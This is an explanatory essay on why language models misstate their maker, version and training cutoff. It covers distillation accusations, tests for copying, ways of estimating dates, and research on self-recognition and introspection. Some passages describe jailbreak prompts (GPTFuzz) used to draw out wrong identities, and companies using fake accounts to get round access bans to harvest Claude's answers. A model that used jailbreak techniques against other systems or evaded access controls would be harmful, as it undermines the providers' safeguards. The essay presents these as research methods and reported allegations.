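Li and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning as a remedy, because none of the four models they class as fine-tuned showed identity confusion, compared with seven of the 23 they class as pretrained. This is weak evidence. If fine-tuned models were confused at the same rate, about 30%, a sample of four would still include no confused models about 24% of the time. All four are also versions of Llama 2, and the pretrained group includes assistants such as GPT-4 that had post-training too.

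### Other assistants' answers on the web

A base model with no identity training answers questions about its maker by predicting what an assistant would say. Suppose that 80% of the replies to "Who made you?" in its pretraining text name OpenAI. The model predicts that text best by giving OpenAI a probability of about 80%, whoever trained it. OpenAI is a likely answer because there are many ChatGPT conversations online, and some models may also get their wrong cutoff dates from those conversations.

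DeepSeek acknowledges that its V3 base model may have learned indirectly from OpenAI's models. In the supplement to its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company states that it pretrained the base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It adds that it "did not intentionally include synthetic data generated by OpenAI" in the last phase of pretraining. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* reports the same acknowledgement.

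According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, media reports in January 2025 suggested that researchers at OpenAI thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek told the referees of its R1 paper that the model had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

These statements cover pretraining text and reasoning examples, but not the example conversations in V3's post-training. Those conversations could also have led V3 to call itself ChatGPT. Stanford CRFM notes that DeepSeek has not fully disclosed how it acquired the data for the steps from V3 to R1. Outsiders can't check DeepSeek's account because the company did not publish the training data with the paper.

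The Chinese company iFlytek gave a similar explanation when its Spark model named OpenAI as its maker and linked to OpenAI's API. According to Li and colleagues, iFlytek denied that Spark was a repackaged ChatGPT and said that widely used datasets contained the OpenAI links.

The Llama results make explanations other than copying more believable. Before post-training, Llama 3.1 70B claimed to be another model more often than any of the Qwen2.5 base models did. Yet of the models Lee and colleagues compared, the post-trained version gave the answers least like GPT-4o's, and they count Llama among the models with little sign of distillation. Web text could account for both results. However, the jailbreak prompts may have produced some of the wrong names, because some of those prompts ask the model to play a role.

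Web text may also help explain errors that appear in one language. Replies in Chinese about an assistant's maker are more likely to name a Chinese company, which could be why Gemini Pro called itself Baidu's Wenxin and Claude Sonnet 4.6 once called itself a DeepSeek model. This is a guess from the pattern of answers, without evidence linking either answer to particular web pages.

### Deliberate distillation

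A developer can also collect another model's answers on purpose and train on them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic calls this a common and legitimate technique that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models. It accuses competitors of using the technique on Claude through fake accounts, in breach of its terms of service and its ban on access from China.

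Anthropic made two sets of accusations in 2026. The figures for Alibaba come from a letter to US senators, as reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026).

| Accused company | Date of accusation | Exchanges with Claude | Fake accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | More than 150,000 | About 24,000 across the first three companies |
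| Moonshot | February 2026 | More than 3.4 million | Included above |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | More than 13 million | Included above |
| Alibaba | June 2026 | Nearly 29 million | 25,000 |

Ruberry (2026) reports in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation that September.

Anthropic says it identified the companies in its February accusations using internet addresses, details attached to the requests and signs of shared infrastructure, and in some cases what other companies had seen on their own platforms. It did not rely on what the accused companies' models called themselves. It traced some DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and matched Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff. It also says MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's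 release.

This is much more specific evidence than a wrong name. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and its post describes the records without publishing them. The records would also show only that a company collected Claude's answers, not how much it used them in training or for which models.

#### The replies

The accused companies said little when the accusations were first reported. None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba had not answered the Chinese newspaper Global Times when the paper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (2026). That article quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who said the accusations were meant to hold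 back China's AI industry.

China's Ministry of Commerce answered more directly in September 2026, calling the American allegations groundless after several US agencies issued a joint advisory about distillation. The ministry argued that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

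The two sides agree that distillation is a normal technique but disagree about whether these companies obtained Claude's answers improperly. How a model introduces itself is not evidence either way, because a model could learn the name Claude from answers that its developer bought, collected through fake accounts or found on a public web page.

#### How well the names fit the accusations

Some wrong names are consistent with copying. MiniMax-M2.5 had the highest rate of wrong identities in Krishna and Jain's test, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 sometimes called itself Claude.

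Other companies' models don't fit the copying explanation well. StepFun's Step-3.5-Flash also often called itself Claude, but Anthropic's February post doesn't mention StepFun. DeepSeek's models have mostly called themselves ChatGPT, which training on Claude's answers wouldn't explain.

ByteDance is another case where a wrong name may not show copying. *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company's founder, Zhang Yiming, barred its researchers from distilling rival models and accepted slower progress as a result. ByteDance's Doubao model almost never gave a wrong name in the test by Lee and colleagues, but its later Seed-2.0-Lite often claimed a wrong identity in Krishna and Jain's test. In a shorter version of that test, Seed-2.0-Lite mostly named OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. If ByteDance kept to the ban, those names must have come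 from a source other than distillation, such as web text. However, the ban is only reported, and the researchers could not check what data went into the model.

A model can also be trained by distillation without taking on the original model's name. According to Anthropic, the February campaigns mainly targeted reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. Answers to coding problems seldom mention who made the assistant, and a developer can easily search for "Claude" and remove the few that do.

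### A product built on another company's network

The most direct form of copying is to build on another company's network or pass users' questions to its API. A model that gives the other company's name might then be correct. For example, if a company put its own label on a Llama model and the model still called itself Llama, it would be naming the underlying network correctly, though not the product.

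The closest example in the survey by Li and colleagues is Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI. An outside developer examined the model's published files and noticed that it used the architecture of Meta's LLaMA without credit, with two tensors (the named blocks of numbers that make up a network) renamed. The discovery didn't depend on anything the model said about itself. Shared architecture alone doesn't show that one company copied another's trained network, because two companies can use the same architecture and still train all the weights separately.

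### Do different outputs rule out copying?

Li and colleagues tried to find out whether the models with identity confusion were copies. They gave each confused model and the model it named the same questions, taken from a public collection called HC3. They then counted how often each answer used nouns, verbs and other parts of speech, and measured the distance between the two sets of frequencies:

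*d* = √ Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ)²

Here *p*ᵢ and *q*ᵢ are the two models' frequencies for part of speech *i*. If one model's words are 30% nouns and 20% verbs, the other's are 26% nouns and 24% verbs, and all other frequencies match, the distance in percentage points is √(4² + 4²) ≈ 5.7. A smaller distance means a more similar mix of parts of speech.

Two sizes of GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart, and versions of other models also resembled each other. The confused models differed much more from the models they named. Li and colleagues conclude that the confusion comes from hallucination, meaning the models made up the names, rather than replication.

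The result is reasonable evidence that these products weren't simply another company's model under a new name, though the measure is rough even for that purpose. Some models from different companies, such as DeepSeek and Yi-34B, looked similar on one part of HC3 and different on another. The comparison also omits Hailuo AI, one of the confused models, because it had no API.

The test does not fully support the conclusion about hallucination. It rules out an identical network, but the name could still come from either distillation or web text. A developer can train a model on ChatGPT's answers and then on millions of other examples that change the length and format of its replies. The model could keep the knowledge and the name even after its mix of nouns and verbs had changed. To check for this, the researchers would have needed to include some models with a known teacher, but they compared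 only versions of the same model.

Lee and colleagues did include such models. DeepSeek had openly trained several Qwen and Llama models on R1's answers. A language model rated how closely these models' solutions to mathematics problems resembled R1's, from 1 (very different) to 5 (very similar).

| Model trained on R1's answers | Similarity to R1, its teacher | Similarity to OpenAI's o1-preview |
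|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B version | 3.77 | 3.65 |
| Llama 70B version | 3.78 | 3.76 |

The Llama version resembled its known teacher barely more than it resembled a model from another company. R1 scored 4.68 for similarity to o1-preview, slightly higher than OpenAI's own o1-mini did. This kind of comparison can therefore miss known distillation, and can give a high score to two models that merely solve problems in a similar way.

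The measure responds to distillation in an easy case. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model on the evaluation data itself, its similarity score on one set of prompts rose from 3.55 after the first pass through the data to 4.22 after the third. The effect would be harder to see in a commercial model, because an outside tester doesn't know which questions the developer used.

### Does a wrong name measure distillation?

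Lee and colleagues disagree with Li and colleagues and treat identity confusion as a sign of distillation. Their test starts with 25 questions, and translations of them, about a model's maker, location and partners. A program called GPTFuzz puts the questions inside jailbreak prompts, keeps the prompts that produce a contradiction and rewrites them for further rounds. A model's score is the share of attempts that produce a contradiction.

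Of the eight models tested, GLM-4-Plus, Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 gave the most suspicious answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Doubao gave almost none. People who checked samples of the strict results for four models agreed with at least 96% of the automatic judge's flags for wrong names. This confirms that the models gave the wrong names, but it doesn't explain why they did.

The researchers' own results show why the score is a poor measure of distillation. They conclude that base models are more distilled than post-trained ones because base models score higher. But post-training doesn't erase the data that a base model has already learned from. It lowered the score of Qwen2.5 7B from 20.8% to 0.1% only by changing the model's answers about itself. The score can also miss distillation, since Phi-4 mostly named Microsoft even though it had GPT models as teachers.

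The prompts also suggest some of the answers. DeepSeek-V3's score falls from 25% to 7% under a stricter version that counts a wrong name only if the prompt contained no identity-related keyword. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the jailbreak prompts are leading or involve role play.

When Qwen-Max misidentified itself, it referred to Claude about 32% of the time, whereas the open Qwen2.5 models mostly referred to GPT. Qwen-Max often refused to play a role and then introduced itself as Claude, in wording very close to Claude's own refusals. Coincidence is less likely to explain a shared refusal than a shared famous name. The wording therefore suggests that Qwen-Max learned from Claude's text, but it doesn't show how Alibaba obtained that text, which could have come from published Claude conversations.

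### How much a wrong name should change one's mind

A wrong name can be evidence of distillation, but it isn't proof. The more often models that weren't distilled also give wrong names, the weaker that evidence is.

Suppose that 30% of models had developers who deliberately trained them on another company's outputs. Suppose also that 40% of these models give a wrong name in some test, compared with 10% of other models. Out of 1,000 models, 300 are distilled and 120 of them give a wrong name. Of the remaining 700, 70 do. The probability that a model with a wrong name is distilled is therefore

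P(distilled | wrong name) = (0.30 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.12 / 0.19 ≈ 63%

In the example, a wrong name roughly doubles the probability that a model was distilled, from 30% to 63%, so more than a third of the models that give a wrong name were not distilled. A correct name lowers the probability only to about 22%, because most distilled models also give the right name.

The result changes a great deal with the assumptions.

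| Assumption | Wrong names, distilled models | Wrong names, other models | Distilled before the test | Distilled, given a wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 40% | 10% | 30% | 63% |
| Web text makes wrong names more common | 40% | 30% | 30% | 36% |
| Jailbreak prompts draw out more errors | 90% | 60% | 30% | 39% |
| Few developers distil rivals' models | 40% | 10% | 5% | 17% |

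The third row shows why a test that produces more wrong names isn't necessarily better at detecting distillation. If the prompts can make most models give a wrong name, a wrong name is only weak evidence that a particular model was distilled.

Asking a model repeatedly what it is doesn't settle whether its developer copied another model. If it says that it is Claude in 20 conversations, all 20 answers may come from the same few web pages or training examples. Treating them as 20 independent pieces of evidence would push the estimated probability of copying close to 100% without good reason.

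Real estimates of the two rates would require giving the same test to a sample of models whose training data is known, some distilled and some not. The studies by Li and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, and Krishna and Jain include too few such models. Krishna and Jain therefore call their results correlational and say they are not concrete evidence.

### What better evidence looks like

The right evidence depends on the kind of copying. If a company may have reused another company's network, researchers can compare the two networks' weights. Long stretches of nearly identical weights would be very hard to explain by chance. If further training has changed the weights, researchers can compare how the two networks process the same text internally. Li and colleagues mention one such method, REEF. Both approaches require access to the networks, which mostly limits them to open models.

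Comparing weights won't reveal ordinary distillation, because a model can learn from another's answers without sharing any of its weights. Comparing output statistics can help if they cover features more distinctive than general style, such as unusual phrases or rare mistakes that both models share. A good test would compare the suspected student with several possible teachers. It would also include models known to have trained on those teachers' answers and models known not to have, to measure how often the method is wrong. A company can prepare for such a test by watermarking its outputs with a hidden statistical pattern. If that pattern turned up in another company's model, it would show that the text had reached the model's training data, though possibly through the web.

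Training records are the best evidence of what a developer did. They can show which answers it used, where it got them and which model it trained on them. An auditor with access to both companies' records could check whether the developer's training examples match answers in the other company's API logs. If many of the matching answers had never appeared on the web, web text could not explain the match.

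## Can a model work out its own cutoff and identity?

A model could get its cutoff or name right in three ways. Someone could tell it, in the prompt or through training examples. It could infer the answer from what it knows about the world. Or it could have some access to its own workings, much as a person can often tell whether they know a phone number before reciting it. A correct answer looks the same in all three cases, so to tell them apart, researchers have to vary the prompt or ask about things that nobody could have taught the model.

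The simplest method is to tell the model its cutoff and identity, as long as the text is correct. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives the model its name, the current date and a cutoff at the end of June 2026. It also warns that users can switch models partway through a conversation, so an earlier message that names a different model or cutoff may have been accurate. Without this warning, a model might treat another model's answer as evidence about itself. Programmers who use the API select a model with a string such as "claude-fable-5-1", so they can copy the name into their own system prompt.

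### Inferring a cutoff from known events

If a model correctly describes an event that nobody could have predicted and that the conversation hasn't mentioned, its training data must run at least to the date of that event. But a model that recalls nothing from a given month may still have trained on text from that month, because training data contains little text about recent months.

GPT-5.4 could have used this reasoning to detect the wrong date that dmarkin found in its prompt. The model could recall news from about a year after that date, which suggested that the prompt was out of date.

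The event has to be chosen carefully. A model may know the date of a future election because the date was fixed years earlier. Its knowledge of an event may also come from its prompt, as with the export-control notice that Willison quotes from the prompt for Claude Opus 5. Asking for "the latest event you know of" is also unreliable, because models tend to give older, more familiar answers, as the OLMo 2 models did when van Adrichem and colleagues asked for recent office-holders. Asking about each month in turn should work better.

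Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs*, tested models' cutoffs from the outside by asking them to pick what happened on a given day from eight options, using daily events from Wikipedia. Errors rose gradually around the cutoff, because models could guess some events just after it and had seen too little about events just before it, so Shankar used the midpoint of the rise as his estimate. For GPT-5.4, this estimate agreed with OpenAI's published date.

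A model that tests itself to estimate its cutoff can't check its answers without an outside source such as web search. It might make up events for a month after its cutoff and treat them as recalled from its training data. Low confidence in those answers would be a useful warning, but some models are confident even about facts they haven't learned.

Even an accurate quiz finds only the effective cutoff, which can be months before the end of the training data. Anthropic gives May 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Opus 5, but Shankar found that it seemed to know no more than earlier models with a January 2026 cutoff. Questions about software package versions gave the same result. A model estimating the end of its training data should therefore choose a date later than the last month it knows well.

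### From the cutoff to today's date

The current date is later still, because developers need time to finish and test a model before release. *How Stale Is Your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) lists cutoffs and release dates for current models. Where the list gives only a month for the cutoff, the last column below counts from the end of that month.

| Model | Training cutoff | Release | Approximate gap |
|---|---|---|---|
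| Claude Opus 5 | May 2026 | 24 July 2026 | 2 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | July 2025 | 15 October 2025 | 2.5 months |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16 February 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 5 months |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | January 2026 | 30 June 2026 | 5 months |
| Llama 4 | August 2024 | 5 April 2025 | 7 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | January 2025 | 19 February 2026 | 12.5 months |

People then use a model for months or years. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* lists both Claude Opus 3, with data up to August 2023, and Claude Fable 5, with data up to January 2026. Anyone who used Opus 3 after Fable 5 came out was using a model whose training data had ended at least 29 months earlier.

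A model with no other clue can estimate the date by adding these delays together:

today ≈ last well-remembered month + correction for thin coverage + release lag + time in service

A hypothetical model recalls many events up to October 2025, two from November and none after that. We can assume that its training data runs three months past the last month it recalls well, and use the table's typical release lag of five months. If people use the model evenly for a year after release, the average question arrives six months in.

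| Step | Months added | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| Last well-remembered month | 0 | October 2025 |
| End of training data | 3 | January 2026 |
| Release | 5 | June 2026 |
| Today | 6 | December 2026 |

The best guess for today's date is 14 months after the last month the model remembers well, but the uncertainty is large. If that month is October 2025, a correction of one month, a release lag of two months and a question on the day of release put today's date in January 2026. A correction of seven months, a lag of 13 months and a full year in service put it in June 2028. "Probably 2026, possibly 2027 or later" is a better answer than a single month. Since none of the delays can be negative, a model that assumes today is in the last month it remembers will almost always guess too early a date.

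A date in the conversation should normally replace this estimate. Gemini 3 Pro rejected the true date in November 2025, only 11 months after its news scores fell, which is an ordinary gap by these figures.

Shankar also asked models for today's date, and their answers correlated fairly well with his estimates of where their knowledge ended. He left out recent OpenAI models because the API adds the real date to every request. The other models might infer the date from what they know, or they might imitate their fine-tuning examples, which are newer for newer models. Van Adrichem and colleagues showed that such examples can determine the year a model states. Either way, a model that gives the end of its knowledge as today's date is wrong, because that date passed before its release.

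Anthropic's prompt for Fable 5.1 supplies both the cutoff and the current date, so the model doesn't have to estimate the date. The prompt tells Claude to admit when it can't know about events after the cutoff, and neither to confirm nor to deny claims about them that it can't check. If a programmer using the API can't supply the date, one sentence telling the model to assume that more than a year has passed since the latest events it can recall would prevent much of the error in its estimate.

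### Why tier and version are harder to infer

A model that works out its cutoff can narrow down which model it is, but several models may share the same date. Anthropic gives January 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 4.7. A model that correctly worked out this date would still have three candidates, and its training text would probably not contain any of their names.

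Variengien asked models to guess which AI model they were. They could give several guesses, each with a probability, and the probabilities didn't have to add up to one. A model could therefore express doubt about its version without picking one, but the models could still identify only their family.

A model with web access and the ability to run code could in principle do better by looking up the models released since its cutoff, taking a public test and comparing its result with their published scores. Suppose three candidates have scores of 50%, 65% and 80% on a test of 100 problems. A model that solves 78 has good reason to choose the third, because chance alone would typically move a score by only four or five points. The match would be less certain if the published scores came from a different test set-or from runs that allowed more time for reasoning. The test also couldn't distinguish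 between two products that run on the same network, such as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

Variengien gave models free access to the web and to coding tools, but the models' views of themselves barely changed. Most of the changes came when a model found its cutoff and inferred that it had been released after that date. That inference is sound, but it only rules out models released before the cutoff.

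The models also estimated their own ability poorly. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Haiku 5.5 gave similar estimates of their scores on the Epoch Capability Index, a measure of overall ability, even though they belong to different tiers. Recent models generally underestimated themselves. Variengien suggests that a model's picture of itself may come more from pretraining text about earlier models than from its own behaviour. Training may reward a model for solving millions of hard problems without teaching it to describe itself as good at them.

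These results come from quick experiments. To estimate its score on the index, a model needs to know how the scale works and how other recent models score on it. It might accurately judge which problems it can solve and still be unable to turn that judgement into a score. A fairer test would ask the model to predict its success on particular problems, then give it those problems.

### Recognising its own writing

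In 2024, Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions testing what models know about themselves and their circumstances. The questions cover a model's identity and training cutoff, and whether it can recognise its own text and predict its own behaviour. All 16 models they tested did better than chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below people on some tasks.

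These questions test different things. A model that names itself correctly may have memorised the answer. Recognising a new piece of its own writing is a more promising sign of introspection, because that answer is harder to memorise.

Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct was good at recognising its own writing in the experiments by G., but it seems to have been recognising the Assistant's style. When the same network wrote summaries as a librarian, the Assistant gave a probability of 0.89 that it had written them, but this fell to 0.05 when the network wrote as a pirate.

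G. compared these judgements with entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token:

H = −Σ *p* log *p*

The sum runs over all possible next tokens. If one token is certain, the entropy is 0. If two tokens are equally likely, it is log 2, or about 0.69. For each of 22 roles, G. measured average entropy while the model read that role's text, once as the Assistant and once in the role itself:

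entropy gap = H(as the Assistant) − H(in the role)

The Assistant was less likely to claim to have written the text when the gap was larger, with a correlation of −0.81 across the roles. Low entropy alone isn't enough to make the model claim a text. It predicted famous passages such as the Declaration of Independence very easily but almost never claimed to have written them.

The answer also changed with the role the prompt assigned. A model told to be a pirate claimed the "dragon" role's summaries as its own with a probability of 0.97, while a model told to be a dragon claimed the pirate's with a probability of only 0.30. For these distinctive roles, the best predictor was how much more easily the model read the text in its role than as the Assistant. G. suggests that the model may be weighing whether its current character or the Assistant wrote the text, but did not test this directly.

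An experiment by G. gives further reason to doubt that the model consults a record of what it has written. G. changed the model's internal activity along a direction associated with entropy. With a strong push towards low entropy, the model claimed nearly every summary as its own, including those by people, with a probability of about 0.99. A push the other way reduced the probability to about 0.05 for both human and model summaries. When G. applied the low-entropy push only to the text before the summary, the probability for human summaries still rose from 0.16 to 0.71, although this did not directly change how the model processed the summary itself.

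Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, tested whether ten models could tell their own text from text by other models, and concluded that they could not. G., however, reports that Llama can make this distinction very accurately. The studies used different models and tasks, which may explain part of the disagreement. Telling AI writing from human writing is also easier than telling two assistants' writing apart.

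Even a model that recognized its own writing perfectly would still need to know which name goes with that style, and its pretraining text cannot include labelled examples of its own finished answers. With web access, it could compare its writing with published samples from several models. But Llama attributed its base model's summaries to itself about as readily as its own, so a model might struggle to distinguish itself from closely related models, which it must do to find its version.

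### Does a wrong name show a lack of self-knowledge?

A model that doesn't know its own version might still know other things about itself. A version number such as "5.5" is a label that a company chooses, and nothing in the network's calculations needs to contain it, so a model with access to its own workings might not find it there. Similarly, people learn their date of birth from parents and documents, not by introspection, and someone who had been told the wrong date could still know whether they were hungry.

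If a model states its own version incorrectly, that is evidence against self-knowledge only if models with self-knowledge make this error less often than models without it. There is little reason to expect that unless the model has information about its version in some form. A better test is whether a model can predict if it will answer a given question correctly, because its internal activity may carry information about that.

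*Do frontier LLMs know what they know* describes a test of this kind that doesn't rely on the model's description of itself. In the Delegate Game, a model can answer a question or hand it over. If it mostly hands over the questions it would have got wrong, it is using some signal about its own knowledge. The probabilities a model assigns to possible answers are known to track how likely those answers are to be correct. The model can't read these probabilities directly, but it may have an internal signal correlated with them. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) argues for avoiding self-reports in such research because models have read so much human writing that they can produce convincing accounts of self-awareness whether or not they are true.

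The format of the conversation can also change what a model reports about itself, without any change to its weights. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) tested eight open models of up to nine billion parameters with and without the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the assistant's. The models produced more disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" and fewer phrases such as "I feel" with the template than without it. In three models, Maczan found a direction in the network's activity that controlled the disclaimers. Adding it made the models disclaim as if the template were present, while a random change of the same size had little effect. A denial of self-knowledge may therefore be part of the Assistant's usual manner.

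None of this shows that models have access to their own workings. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) argue that models can learn about themselves by introspection, which they define as access that outside observers don't have. If a model can introspect in this sense, it should be able to predict its own behaviour better than a second model that has studied the same behaviour. A model's ability to infer its own cutoff is a poor test of introspection because outsiders can infer it too. Pęzik and colleagues estimated cutoffs from the models' answers alone.

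In another kind of experiment, concept injection, researchers add the internal pattern for a concept to a running network and test whether the model notices. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated several such experiments on a wide range of models and calls the results "fairly messy". Other factors, including models' trained tendency to deny having mental states, could explain much of what looked like introspection. Shiller concludes that these factors weaken the case for introspection but don't settle the question, partly because outsiders can't run the tests on the leading companies' models.

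The name a model gives for itself, right or wrong, is weak evidence about its self-knowledge, because the model may have memorised it. A developer could test this by fine-tuning one copy of a model to give the right version and another to give a false one. If each copy repeated the version in its examples, as the OLMo 2 models did with shifted years, giving the right version would take no more self-knowledge than giving the false one. Both copies could then take the Delegate Game. If they did equally well, the name a model gives would be separate from its ability to judge what it knows.
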